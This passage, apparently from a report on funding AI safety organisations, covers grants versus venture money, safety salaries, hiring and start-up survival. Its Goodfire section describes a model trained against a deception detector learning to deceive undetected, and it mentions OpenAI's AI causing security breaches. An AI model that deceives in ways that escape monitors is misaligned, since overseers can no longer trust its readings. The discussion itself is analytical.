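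Coordinal and Luthien both received early funding, but Coefficient Giving later turned Coordinal down, and Luthien closed. Luthien's founder has since raised more on Manifund for his next project than he did for Luthien, so the early grants may have made it easier for him to get further funding, though not for the organisation.

None of these histories can show what would have happened without the first grant. Public records list the grants a team received but seldom those it was refused, so they make fundraising look smoother than it was. They also rarely show which funders talked to each other. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders spoke to Manifund's regrantors before deciding. If they did, the fund's $455,000 may partly reflect the regrantors' judgement rather than a separate assessment.

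### What funders could publish

The funders could answer much of this because they know whom they turned down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has its recommenders' valuations of the applicants they assessed, Lightcone Commons has its staff's star ratings, and Coefficient Giving has written proposals and its staff's views of them. Manifund's proposals are already public, so an outsider could follow up the teams that failed to raise money there, but without scores it is hard to tell which of them came close.

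A useful data release would give the date of each application, the amount requested, the score or rank, the decision and the amount granted. It would also record whether the team was still working one, three and five years later, and how much it had raised from other funders. Funders would have to look for the teams they refused as carefully as the ones they backed, or they would count a team that had only changed its name as a failure.

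Confidentiality is a reasonable worry in a field this small, where a date and a budget may be enough to identify a team. But the Energy Department gave Howell access to rejected applicants' names and ranks as an unpaid employee without ever publishing them, and the published work names only winners. The six science funders each extracted their own records using a shared program and passed on only averages and totals. AI safety funders could do the same, and pooling their records would show whether a team that one funder refused had found money from another.

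A study would need to pool several funding rounds, because each round has few applicants who narrowly win or narrowly lose. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the Dutch one, it would need about 90 narrow winners and 90 narrow losers. For an effect as large as that of the Energy Department's grants on venture capital, it would need about 240 of each. A round with 200 applications might supply 20 of each, so the two studies would take about five and 12 rounds. At one round a year, the larger study would take more than a decade. If Lightcone Commons runs a round every three months, as its founder hopes, it could gather enough applicants for the larger study in three years, although repeat applicants would slow it down.

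The S-process also doesn't divide applicants clearly into funded and unfunded, because several recommenders can each give an applicant part of what it asked for. A funder could create a clear division by drawing lots. It would fund its clear favourites as usual, then give grants to ten applicants chosen at random from the 20 it found hardest to separate. If the funder really can't tell those 20 apart, this would have almost no effect on the quality of the applicants it funds. Any later difference between the two groups would result from either the grants or chance, and with enough rounds chance would become an unlikely explanation.

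## How does early funding affect whom a new organisation can hire?

Somebody deciding whether to join a new team can count only on the grant it already has, though that grant may help it win another. Suppose two founders on the lean budget of $20,000 a month have a $500,000 grant. After six months they offer a researcher $140,000 a year, the top of the range Timaeus advertised in 2025. Payroll taxes and benefits bring the cost to about $13,400 a month, so the remaining money would last the three of them about 11 months. With a $200,000 grant, it would last about two. Somebody with a mortgage or a work visa may reasonably want a year or more of funding, and the best candidates may also have an offer from an AI company that pays several times as much.

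A funder could provide some of that security cheaply by promising three months' pay if the organisation closes. Honouring the promise would cost about $40,000, so with a 30% chance of closure, the expected cost would be about $12,000.

### What safety jobs pay

Salaries differ a lot even among nonprofits. METR (2026), the nonprofit whose research tasks Coordinal used, pays close to the salary in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* posting. FAR.AI, which has more than 40 staff, offers much less in its postings for a *Research Lead*, a *Senior Research Engineer* and a *Research Scientist*. Kairos, a young nonprofit that trains people for the field, offers even less in its *Founding Generalist* posting, as does Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative in its posting for a *Research Manager, AI Safety*, a role supporting researchers.

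| Employer | Post | Advertised pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher or engineer | $350,000–$500,000, plus shares |
| METR | Member of technical staff | $286,000–$503,000 |
| FAR.AI | *Research Lead* | $170,000–$270,000 |
| FAR.AI | *Senior Research Engineer* | $150,000–$250,000 |
| FAR.AI | *Research Scientist* | $120,000–$190,000 |
| Kairos | Founding generalist | $90,000–$150,000 |
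| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Research manager | $100,000–$145,000 |

Anthropic's salary range is a little under three times FAR.AI's range for a research scientist, and shares make the gap much wider. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that a typical researcher at a leading AI company earns about $1 million a year in total, or five to eight times FAR.AI's range. This is a rough estimate based on pay data for mid-level OpenAI researchers.

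The most sought-after researchers earn over $30 million. Epoch AI argues that small differences in skill can produce large differences in pay, because one researcher's work can reach a billion users and two good researchers can't always replace an excellent one. If so, a start-up might find someone nearly as good for a small fraction of the cost.

Matching even the bottom of METR's salary range would pay the new researcher four times what either founder earns, and the money would last eight months instead of 11. Most founders therefore need people who care enough about the work, or have enough savings, to accept less. AI companies have made some of their staff rich enough to do this. An engineer with a few million dollars in Anthropic shares can afford to work for $140,000, at least if the shares can be sold.

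Nonprofits may have an advantage in hiring foreign candidates. METR tells applicants that, as a nonprofit, it doesn't have to enter the US lottery for H-1B work visas. But a candidate may hesitate to tie a visa to an employer that has enough money for 11 months.

### The shortage of supervisors

More money would solve only part of the hiring problem. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so technical organisations hire mainly people who can choose their own problems and work almost unsupervised.

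Supervisors' time is scarce and a bad hire wastes it, so these employers rely most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a reference from a colleague whose standards they know. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

MATS Research chose which organisations to interview, summarised its impressions rather than counting answers, and held few interviews about governance work. It also runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in finding that fellowships matter. The shortage of supervisors is more believable because it is an awkward finding for a programme that mostly trains juniors.

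A two-person start-up has very little time for supervision. If a junior works 40 hours a week at a fraction *p* of a founder's productivity and takes up *s* hours of the founders' time, then:

net gain in founder-hours per week = 40*p* − *s*

If *p* is 0.2 and *s* is 12 for the first six months, the founders lose four hours a week. If *p* then rises to 0.5 and *s* falls to 5, they gain 15 hours a week and need about seven weeks to recover the lost time. A team with less than seven and a half months of money therefore loses time overall by hiring this junior. With 11 months of money, the founders gain about 220 hours overall, and with two years, about 1,070. These numbers are only illustrative, but the length of a grant matters as well as its size, because extra money doesn't make the junior learn faster, while a longer runway gives the team more time to benefit from the training.

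A senior researcher with a *p* of 0.9 who needs two hours of attention adds 34 hours a week from the start. The founders have time for that but can't afford the salary. A junior is within their budget, but they have no time to train one. Hiring a research manager is hard to justify for one or two juniors, though several start-ups in the same building could perhaps share one.

Founders can also avoid hiring. The people MATS Research interviewed said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, because they notice when generated code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and build something that has to be rewritten. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Founders who know what they want can already give much of that work to AI agents, and $13,400 a month pays for a lot of them. A small team wouldn't be unusual,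 since the median seed-stage company covered by Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* has four employees.

### Trials that somebody else pays for

Employers who can afford it test candidates at length. FAR.AI's hiring process for a *Research Lead* includes a five-day paid trial and structured reference calls, and takes each candidate about 50 hours. METR's *Careers* page describes in-person trials of about two days.

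In a fellowship, a mentor can watch somebody work for months while a donor or another employer pays. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lasts five months and provides $8,400 a month for living costs and about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $117,000 per fellow. A start-up that hires a former fellow on the mentor's recommendation benefits from that trial without paying for it.

However, the organisations that supply the mentors get to know the fellows before other employers do. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to join it full time. A start-up that pays less may be choosing partly from people Anthropic didn't want, though some fellows will have preferred to go elsewhere. Founders could mentor fellows if a programme accepts them as mentors, but they have little time to do so.

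MATS Research reports that three-month projects often fail to show whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Some organisations still wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four to five times as many people. A two-person start-up needs people who can work independently more than it needs a large choice of candidates, so the longer trial suits it better.

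MATS Research also proposes that mentors give each fellow a standard written assessment covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence. That would especially help founders with few contacts, as long as mentors were honest about the weaknesses of people they wanted to see hired.

New organisations also need people who can recruit, manage and run programmes. Kairos and Constellation started the Generator Residency in Berkeley to train them. The organisers thought that openings for such work often drew hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five met the core requirements. In summer 2026, the 27 residents each received a stipend of $6,000 a month, along with free housing and money for projects.

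Some residents worked as chiefs of staff at new or growing organisations. One spent more time on recruiting than on anything else, writing job descriptions, setting up the hiring system and contacting candidates for a founder who was just starting out. Another built a directory where several programmes can share what they know about consenting applicants. If it works, a founder who doesn't know whom to ask for a reference could search it.

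The organisers aim to find jobs within 12 months for most of the residents who want them, so the first cohort's results are due in summer 2027. Kairos' *Head of Generator* posting, which closed in September 2026, offered $140,000 for someone to run further rounds. A residency can provide a new organisation with a chief of staff for a summer, but the organisation still needs money for a salary to hire one in September.

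### Would a respected funder attract applicants?

Candidates judge the organisation too, and its backers may influence them. *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* (Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) analyses an experiment on AngelList Talent, a job site for start-ups. In early 2020, the site added badges to its search results. One marked companies with a top investor, with text such as "Same Investor as Facebook", and another marked companies that had raised money in the past six months. The site chose at random which users could see each badge, so the researchers could compare interest in the same company with and without it. The sample had 8,187 users and about 17,000 companies.

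The top-investor badge raised the chance of a click by 30% and the chance of a completed application by 67%, or about three extra applications for every 1,000 times a company appeared in the results. It added 0.94 percentage points to the click rate of early-stage companies and 0.33 points to that of later-stage ones. Candidates with more experience, a degree from a leading university or a graduate degree responded about as strongly as the others. So if a company would have received 100 applications without the badge, two of them from suitable candidates, it should receive 167 with the badge, about three of them from suitable candidates.

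Bernstein and colleagues found no significant effect from the "recently funded" badge. Only 4% of search results were for recently funded companies, compared with 14% for companies with a top investor, so a small effect would have been harder to detect. The site didn't record who was hired, but companies were about as likely to ask for an introduction to applicants who had seen the top-investor badge as to the rest. This suggests that the extra applicants the badge attracted were good enough to consider.

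A respected grantmaker's name might work in a similar way, since a new safety organisation is at least as hard to judge as an early-stage company. The badge also had more effect in San Francisco, New York and Boston, where job seekers probably know more about investors. People already in AI safety likewise tend to know the field's funders.

A funder's name may help a nonprofit recruit less than an investor's name helps a startup. An investor's backing suggests that employees' shares may one day be valuable, but nonprofit staff have no shares. A funder's name also does less to distinguish an employer when its competitors have the same funder. Coefficient Giving funds so much of the field that several organisations competing for the same candidate may all be able to mention it. Engineers outside the field may never have heard of Coefficient Giving.

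A job board for safety work could test this by showing funders' names to a random half of its users. It could also test showing how many months of salaries the organisation has the money to pay, which may be more useful than the funder's name to someone considering a job at a nonprofit with one grant.

### New people or the same people?

When a start-up hires somebody, the field doesn't necessarily gain a worker. For example, new organisations might hire ten people, four from outside AI safety and six from other safety employers. The field gains seven people if those employers replace three of the six with newcomers to the field and leave the other posts empty, but only four if they can't replace anybody.

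An organisation loses more when the person who leaves was supervising others. A senior researcher who moves to a two-person start-up may leave three juniors without a mentor. But hiring by start-ups can also help. MATS Research found that a few larger organisations had room for more people but were held back by internal limits on staff numbers. A start-up can hire the people those organisations had to turn away. A researcher who moves to a start-up may also do better work on a question they chose.

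Research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 junior people in 2026, more than established institutions can supervise. A start-up enlarges the AI safety field when it hires someone who would otherwise have left. But start-ups have good reason to prefer people who need little supervision, and those people are the most likely to have a safety job already.

To find out how often new organisations hire people who would have worked in AI safety anyway, funders could ask each grantee where its staff came from and what other offers they had, and ask the previous employers whether they filled the posts and with whom. They could also check whether the candidates who came second were working in AI safety a year later. If most were, the people who got the jobs would probably have found other safety work too. If grants and salaries rose quickly while the number of people in the field barely changed,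 that would also suggest that much of the new money was going towards competition for the same staff.

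## What changes when the money comes from investors instead of donors?

A company can offer new researchers shares as well as a salary, and it can raise money from people who would never donate. But its founders have to try to make a profit for those investors, and a lot of valuable safety work isn't profitable.

### Who can claim what

A donor gets no share of the organisation. Donors can attach conditions to a grant and ask for reports, but their main power is to refuse the next one. An investor with a SAFE usually has no vote until the SAFE turns into shares. In a priced round, the company and its investors agree on the company's value, and the investors buy shares immediately. These are normally preferred shares, whose owners get their money back before the founders get anything.

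| | Grant | SAFE | Priced round |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the funder gets | A promise to spend the money on an agreed purpose | Shares at the next priced round | Preferred shares now |
| Control | Conditions on the grant | Usually none | Votes, and often a board seat and vetoes |
| If the organisation closes | Unspent money returns to the donor or goes to other charitable work | Investor gets up to the original sum, after debts | Investors get up to the original sum, after debts and before the founders |
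| What founders must show next | Useful work | Signs that the company could be worth a lot, such as paying customers | Fast growth, or a buyer |

Suppose two founders own 9.6 million shares, and an investor puts in $200,000 through a SAFE with a cap of $5 million that includes the investor's own money. That entitles the investor to at least 4% of the company just before the next round ($200,000 ÷ $5 million). A year later, a venture fund values the company at $12 million and invests $3 million. Leaving out any shares reserved for future staff, the conversion works like this:

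1. The SAFE becomes 400,000 shares, or 4% of what is now 10 million.
2. The fund pays $1.20 a share ($12 million ÷ 10 million) and receives 2.5 million new shares.
3. The founders now own 76.8% of the company, the fund 20% and the SAFE investor 3.2%.

The SAFE investor in effect paid $0.50 a share, so the $200,000 investment is now worth $480,000. If the fund had valued the company at $4 million, the cap would have made no difference, because the SAFE would have converted at the fund's price. The investor would have held 5% of the company before the new money came in, worth $200,000.

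Now suppose growth stalls and the company sells for $2 million. The fund and the SAFE investor are repaid first, up to the $3.2 million they put in. If their claims rank equally, the fund gets $1.875 million, the SAFE investor gets $125,000 and the founders get nothing. The founders may therefore prefer to gamble on a bigger sale, even when a modest one would put a useful safety tool in the hands of an organisation able to maintain it.

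Investors also want founders to aim for a big sale, because a few big winners produce about half of all venture returns, as Kerr and colleagues found. A policy institute certain to do steady, good work for a decade would deserve a grant, but it would be a poor investment because it has no prospect of such a sale.

### Donations that might come back

Some money falls between a grant and an investment. For its second batch, the accelerator Seldon Labs raised money from donors through a SAFE. Donors give money to Manifund, which acts as fiscal sponsor and invests it in Seldon. If Seldon makes a profit for its investors, the donors' share goes into their Manifund balances, which they can give to other projects. Seldon spends the money on running the programme and on its own investments in the start-ups, so donors get a return only if the start-ups do well enough that Seldon does too.

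How much the possible return matters depends on how patient the donor is. A $50,000 donation with a 10% chance of turning into $1 million after ten years has an expected return of $100,000. But many AI safety donors think the next few years matter most, and a donor who values a dollar in ten years at 20 cents today would value that return at $20,000. That donor should treat the remaining $30,000 of the donation as an ordinary grant and ask whether Seldon's programme is worth that much.

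The arrangement removes personal profit as a motive, since the donor can only give the return away. It doesn't remove commercial pressure on Seldon or its companies, which have ordinary investors as well. Seldon says one of its most likely failures is that some companies will "drift away from safety-critical problems" despite its guidance. If that happens, it expects to still have several competent teams making tools related to AI security, but with less impact.

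### Ought and Elicit

A nonprofit can also turn its work into a company. Ought set out to use machine learning to help people reason well. It changed direction several times, at one point running a prediction market, and eventually built Elicit, a tool that finds research papers and extracts information from them. In September 2023, Ought announced that it had sold its intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, also called Elicit (Ought, 2023). Most of Ought's staff moved to the company, and Ought kept a stake in it.

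American charities can't sell their assets cheaply to insiders, so it matters who approved the sale. Ought left the decision to three directors with no stake in the new company, the researchers Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and got an independent valuation.

Elicit raised $9 million at the time of the split, when it had over 200,000 users a month. In early 2025, with twice as many users, it raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million.

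*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, written by a contractor who had mapped the field for MATS Research, likens the deal to OpenAI's change from nonprofit to company, which some critics call a theft. The contractor wondered how Ought's donors felt about a company "built on research that a non-profit's donors paid for". Manifund's Austin Chen replied that they were probably happy. He estimated from Ought's tax filings, with some help from Claude, that Ought had spent about $10 million over its life and recovered about $8 million by selling Elicit shares, which it can now spend on its mission again. Chen thought Ought had already given about $1 million to Lightcone, the nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons, for AI tools that help people find out what is true.

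Chen is a friend of Elicit's founders, and his figures are rough. ProPublica's summary of the tax filings, *Ought Inc*, lists revenue of $2.16 million and total assets of $1.96 million for 2024. If Chen is right, most of the $8 million came in after 2024. Ought's announcement gives neither the valuation nor the size of its stake, so outsiders can't judge whether the charity got a fair price.

Still, donors recover nothing from an ordinary grant, so getting back 80% would be unusually good. The last donors before the sale have the most reason to complain. Ought received $5 million in grants and contributions in the year to February 2023, according to Cause IQ, which is about half of what Chen thinks it ever spent. Seven months later, it sold its main asset and expected to do very little for the next few years. Those donors may have known about the plan and approved of it, but any who meant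 to fund a research nonprofit were left with a dormant one and an indirect interest in a software company.

Recovering the money also doesn't show that Elicit makes AI safer. Its users include people at drug companies and OpenAI, and helping researchers find papers speeds up every kind of research. In 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, didn't think Elicit was making the world much worse, but it wasn't obvious to him that it was making the world better.

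### Goodfire

Goodfire has been a company since it began in June 2024. It works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks function internally. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* records a $7 million seed round that August. Goodfire raised another $50 million in April 2025 in a round led by Menlo Ventures, and its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 it raised $150 million more at a valuation of $1.25 billion, which it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Torrence, in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, puts the total raised at $209 million.

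Goodfire's partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre. It has used interpretability to halve the rate at which a language model made things up. It also examined a model trained on biological data and found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Customers in medicine have good reasons to pay for this work, but a marker for Alzheimer's does little to reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system.

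Some safety researchers object to another part of the business, which Goodfire calls "intentional design" and which uses interpretability findings about a model to guide its training. Suppose a detector picks up the internal pattern that usually appears when a model is deceiving someone. If developers only monitor the detector, it can alert them to deception. If they train the model to stop setting it off, the model may become honest, or it may learn to deceive in a way the detector misses, and the readings would look equally reassuring in both cases. Goodfire argues that interpretability can do the most good in training because it lets developers correct a model's behaviour precisely. Developers could reserve some detectors for checks, but a company that sells better training has less reason to keep its best tools out of it.

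In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. This is strong evidence that an AI company can want interpretability enough to pay for it.

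But a sale could also take Goodfire's tools and staff away from everybody else, including Anthropic, one of its investors. If Goodfire sold for $5 billion, the shares that investors bought for $150 million in February would be worth about $600 million. To be worth $5 billion as an independent company, Goodfire might need around $500 million in annual revenue, assuming the market valued it at ten times revenue. Few products that only make AI safer bring in that much.

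### How much have investors put in?

Goodfire accounts for a large part of the venture money in AI safety companies. Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera, which mostly sell tests of AI systems or protection against attacks on them, have together raised at least $218 million. Adding Goodfire brings the total to about $430 million, so roughly half of the money went to security companies.

The total depends heavily on which companies count as safety companies. Including Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, multiplies it by eight. The company has raised $3 billion and has an estimated 50 employees. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* found that its entire public output was a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. Many people in the field would consider the company part of what they are worried about, because it is trying to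 build superintelligence itself.

### The case for companies

AE Studio, a consultancy that also does alignment research, has made the fullest case for safety start-ups. It argues that investors can provide much more money than donors, especially for ambitious projects that established institutions consider too risky. Successful companies also produce experienced founders and rich employees, who can fund later projects.

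AE Studio's 2024 argument about money is weaker now, because Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution was larger than Goodfire's biggest round. Investors are still much quicker than some donors. They are also less likely to share the opinions of the field's main funders, so a team that those funders misjudge can get another chance at funding, but only if it has something to sell.

Selling to customers also gives founders feedback. A founder who can't tell whether a research programme is making AI safer can solve a smaller problem and see whether anybody pays for the solution. Arkose, by contrast, closed without learning what evidence its funders had wanted. AE Studio admits that sales are an indirect guide, because customers can be wrong about a product. For example, a company that buys a monitoring tool may never face an AI system that could defeat the tool.

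Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, now runs a fund for AI safety companies. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he compares AI safety with cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry that makes online business possible. He expects AI to follow the same course, because businesses won't rely on systems they can't trust. His fund has invested in Lucid Computing, which proves where in the world an AI model is running, and in the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents.

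The comparison works best where an accident hurts the buyer. A bank that loses its customers' data pays for much of the damage, so it has a reason to buy protection. If an AI model helps someone make a pathogen, nearly all the victims will be people who never bought anything from the developer. The developer will spend too little on prevention unless the law or an insurer makes it bear the cost. Ralston himself writes that some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned AI systems, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions". Even if all commercial safety work succeeds, it can leave the most serious risks to donors and governments.

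### What will customers pay for?

While running Coordinal Research, Jacques Thibodeau asked in *What makes an AI startup net positive for safety* which companies were worth starting. He had found few markets that were both large and important for safety, apart from cybersecurity and evaluation. Whatever he proposed, he kept hearing objections: that evaluating AI models did the AI companies' work for them, that protecting models against users who try to get round their rules solved a problem that would disappear anyway, and that automating safety research meant automating AI research in general.

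One of two complaints from Thibodeau's critics was that a product adds little if companies would buy it from somebody else anyway. Chimera Cybersecurity, another of Ralston's investments, uses AI to protect small businesses from digital attacks. This is useful, but security investors have good reason to fund such a company without help from anybody worried about AI. An experienced safety researcher who joins it gives up other work to add little that wouldn't have happened anyway.

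The more serious complaint is that some products make AI more dangerous. Thibodeau wrote after former Epoch AI staff had started Mechanize, which builds training environments. A training environment is a simulated task, such as fixing a program, that an AI model attempts thousands of times. Software scores each attempt, and high scores reinforce whatever the model did. AI companies buy these environments to make their models more capable.

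An evaluation start-up can easily drift into selling training tasks to AI companies, because an automatically scored test of what an AI agent can do can also be used to train one. Suppose a team builds 200 tasks to find out whether agents can conduct AI research unaided. A government institute might buy them once, as a warning system. An AI company might pay far more to train on them, and want another 200 next month. If money is short and the founders accept the larger order, they could end up speeding up AI development without having changed their minds about safety.

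AE Studio argues that small companies can hardly affect the speed of AI development, because far more people already work on making AI more capable than on making it safe. This argument has some merit. If there are 100 capability researchers for every safety researcher, a team that helps both sides equally adds 100 times as much to safety, proportionally. But the argument is weaker when the company's product targets a bottleneck in AI development. AE Studio also reports that about 70% of the more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers it surveyed disagreed that alignment work should be ruled out if it might also make AI more capable. Most of them therefore accept some risk of this kind, but the survey doesn't show how large the risk is for a company under pressure to grow.

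Habryka agreed that most start-ups do no harm, and thought the harmful ones were mainly those trying to build very powerful AI or speed up AI research. He worried that people in AI safety are unusually likely to start such companies, because their main commercial advantage is that they took powerful AI seriously before others did. Another commenter claimed that every company started by safety-conscious people had made things worse, then narrowed this to companies developing general-purpose AI at the frontier. The narrower claim is compatible with the view of a third commenter, who listed Goodfire among the companies that help.

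The disagreement is about which customers a start-up will depend on in its third year. A company that sells insurance standards can grow without making any model more capable, but one that helps people do AI research faster probably can't, whatever its founders intend. Before investing, a donor or safety-minded investor could ask the founders to name the most profitable product they could make and say whether they would sell it.

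### Can the legal form protect the mission?

Goodfire and Elicit are both public benefit corporations, and Seldon says it helped start-ups in its first batch become them too. This legal form, which is different from the private "B Corp" certification, gives directors legal protection if they turn down profit for the sake of the company's stated purpose. But it gives outsiders very little power to make them do so. In Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the purpose, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares between them. Shareholders also elect the directors and can turn the company into an ordinary one by majority vote. If Goodfire's directors and most of its shareholders wanted to sell to OpenAI, its public benefit status probably wouldn't stop them.

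Ownership by a charity can protect a company's mission more, as long as the charity has control. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have greatly reduced its nonprofit's power over the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, intervened, and the nonprofit kept formal control when the company became a public benefit corporation in 2025. No public official has a comparable duty to protect the mission of a start-up with no charitable owner.

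Formal control still has limits. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff, many of whom had money at stake in the company, demanded his return, and he was back within days. According to the New Zealand news site Scoop, University of Auckland researchers see OpenAI's later agreement to supply the US Department of War as evidence that a company is more likely to drift from its mission when it focuses more on revenue.

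A minority stake like Ought's brings in money without that control. Coefficient Giving donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which leaves the company with one fewer shareholder who knows or cares about AI safety.

Founders can write stronger protections themselves. They can keep a majority of the votes, list products the company may not sell, or give a charity a special share with a veto over any sale. One commenter on Thibodeau's post suggested selling somebody an option to buy the company for $1 billion. If the company became worth $5 billion, the holder would take the other $4 billion, so the founders and investors would gain nothing from growth beyond $1 billion. They would then be less tempted to chase the largest market regardless of the consequences. But Goodfire could not have reached its $1.25 billion valuation if it had sold such an option. Venture funds, which rely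 on a few huge successes, would also pay less for shares in a company that had sold one.

Investors are most likely to accept such terms when several are competing to invest. Founders with two months of money left will find it much harder to insist on a veto.

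## How many new organisations survive?

Some founders with two months of money left find neither an investor nor a donor, and their organisation closes. Nobody knows how often this happens in AI safety. Public records suggest it is very rare, but they are bound to miss many of the organisations that close this way.

### Two public counts

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research. In September 2025, 67 of them (96%) were active. The three he marks as closed are the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the technical research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and a research group at New York University. None of these was a recent start-up relying on its first grants.

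McAleese estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical safety in 2025, and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He puts growth at 24% a year for technical organisations, 21% for their staff, and about 30% for both non-technical organisations and their staff. At 24% a year, the number of technical organisations doubles in a little over three years. The non-technical staff figures don't fit together well, because going from 100 people to 500 in three years takes growth of 71% a year. The 2022 estimate was probably too low.

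He found the organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, then used their websites to estimate their staff numbers. Commenters pointed out that he had missed Chinese groups and dozens of others. One said that the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had about 18 people working on technical safety, while he had counted 10. These mistakes affect the estimated size of the field more than the survival rate. The bigger problem for the survival rate is that searches mostly find organisations that still have a working website. The non-technical table has no column for closures, and it leaves out the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025. MIRI is listed as closed in the technical table and active in the non-technical one because it had switched to communications and policy.

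The other dataset is a chronology of 323 events in the field between 2005 and June 2026. Since the start of 2024, it lists 31 foundings and eight closures or changes of focus. Most of the eight were changes of focus. Over the whole 21 years, the chronology records only three closures: the Future of Humanity Institute, a safety team inside OpenAI, and the FTX Future Fund, which was a funder. It has no closed start-up either. Its compiler took recent foundings from an analysis of field growth on the Effective Altruism Forum, evidently McAleese's, so neither dataset independently confirms the other.

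The chronology lists 24 organisations founded in 2024 and only seven founded in 2025. The drop may not be real, because people compiling such lists can take a year or more to notice a two-person organisation.

A better count may be coming. A MATS Research contractor, who wrote *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, spent several weeks in spring 2026 trying to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and spending. MATS was expected to publish the results later in the year, but doesn't appear to have done so by early December. Even a complete list from one spring would be of little use for measuring survival until somebody checked the same organisations a few years later.

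### Why the lists look so healthy

Suppose 100 organisations start and 50 of them close. Ten of the 50 leave a trace, such as a farewell post, and the other 40 let their websites lapse. Somebody who compiles a list afterwards finds 60 organisations, 50 of them active, and reports a survival rate of 83%. The true rate is 50%. This is survivorship bias, and it gets worse as fewer closures leave a trace:

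apparent survival = survivors ÷ (survivors + closures that left a trace)

The same reasoning can run backwards from McAleese's 67 active organisations and three closures. The table assumes that he found every surviving organisation.

| Share of closures that left a trace | Closures that really happened | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 96% |
| One in five | 15 | 82% |
| One in ten | 30 | 69% |
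| One in twenty | 60 | 53% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The calculation doesn't work for start-ups, because the list has no closed start-ups to scale up from.

The organisations are also young. In McAleese's technical table, 53 were founded in 2021 or later, including 15 in 2024. A team that received an 18-month grant in mid-2024 would still have been spending it when he counted. Luthien and Timaeus were both on his list of active organisations, but Luthien has since closed and Timaeus has merged into Resolution.

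Leaving out organisations that closed also inflates the growth rate. His table has 16 organisations that existed in 2020 and 67 that were active in 2025, or growth of 33% a year. If ten more existed in 2020 but have since closed and aren't in the table, the true rate was 21%. The field has certainly grown a lot, but the table may overstate how fast.

Some people try to record which organisations have closed. *Map of AI Safety v2* announced a directory on the website AISafety.com with a "graveyard" for discontinued projects. This helps only if someone notices the closures. In March 2026 the map still listed the New York University group that McAleese marks as closed in 2024, and Ought, which has been largely dormant since its 2023 sale to Elicit. The people who keep these records can also run out of money. A stored copy of AI Watch, an older database of people and organisations in the field,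 was last updated in May 2023 and includes a request for funds.

*Postmortems & retrospectives*, an index on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects voluntary accounts of projects that ended or went badly. Writing one takes some effort. The person running *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)*, a project to map the questions in AI policy research, stopped after a funder turned down a request for money, but still published a summary and the unfinished map. Most people in that position probably move on to another job without writing an account.

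### Following each year's start-ups

To track survival, a researcher could list every organisation that received its first grant in a given year, such as 2022, and look for all of them after one, three and five years. Any that vanished would still be on the list, so the researcher would have to account for them. Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for charities in global health and animal welfare, already groups its charities by launch year on its website. This is close to the list a researcher would need, provided the closed charities stay on the page.

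Starting from grants also settles what counts as an organisation. The MATS contractor kept finding abandoned websites with a statement of the problem and an email address. The survival rate is very low if those count as organisations, and much higher if only groups with paid staff do. Using the first grant gives each organisation a clear start date and excludes the abandoned websites, though it also excludes teams that live on savings.

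Some organisations will be impossible to trace, so a study should report survival as a range, counting the untraced organisations first as all closed and then as all working. If a researcher follows 40 start-ups for three years and finds 22 working, ten closed and eight that don't answer, the survival rate is between 55% and 75%. For the 11 organisations in Catalyze Impact's pilot, most of which have an unconfirmed status, the range is 9% to 73%, which is too wide to be useful.

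Recent start-ups can go into the calculation without waiting five years for them. The trick is to work out the survival rate for each year of life separately and multiply. Say that 100 start-ups have all been running for at least a year, and ten closed during it. Of the 90 that remained, 50 started early enough to have a second year on record, and ten of those closed during it:

two-year survival = (90 ÷ 100) × (40 ÷ 50) = 72%

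Dividing all 20 closures by all 100 start-ups would imply a survival rate of 80%, because it counts the 40 youngest as if they had already survived their second year.

Tax records could help to trace American nonprofits. A charity automatically loses its tax exemption if it files no return for three years in a row, so a closure eventually shows up in the records, though often long afterwards. Projects that never left their fiscal sponsor can't be traced this way because they had no tax records of their own, and many of the smallest first grants go to such projects.

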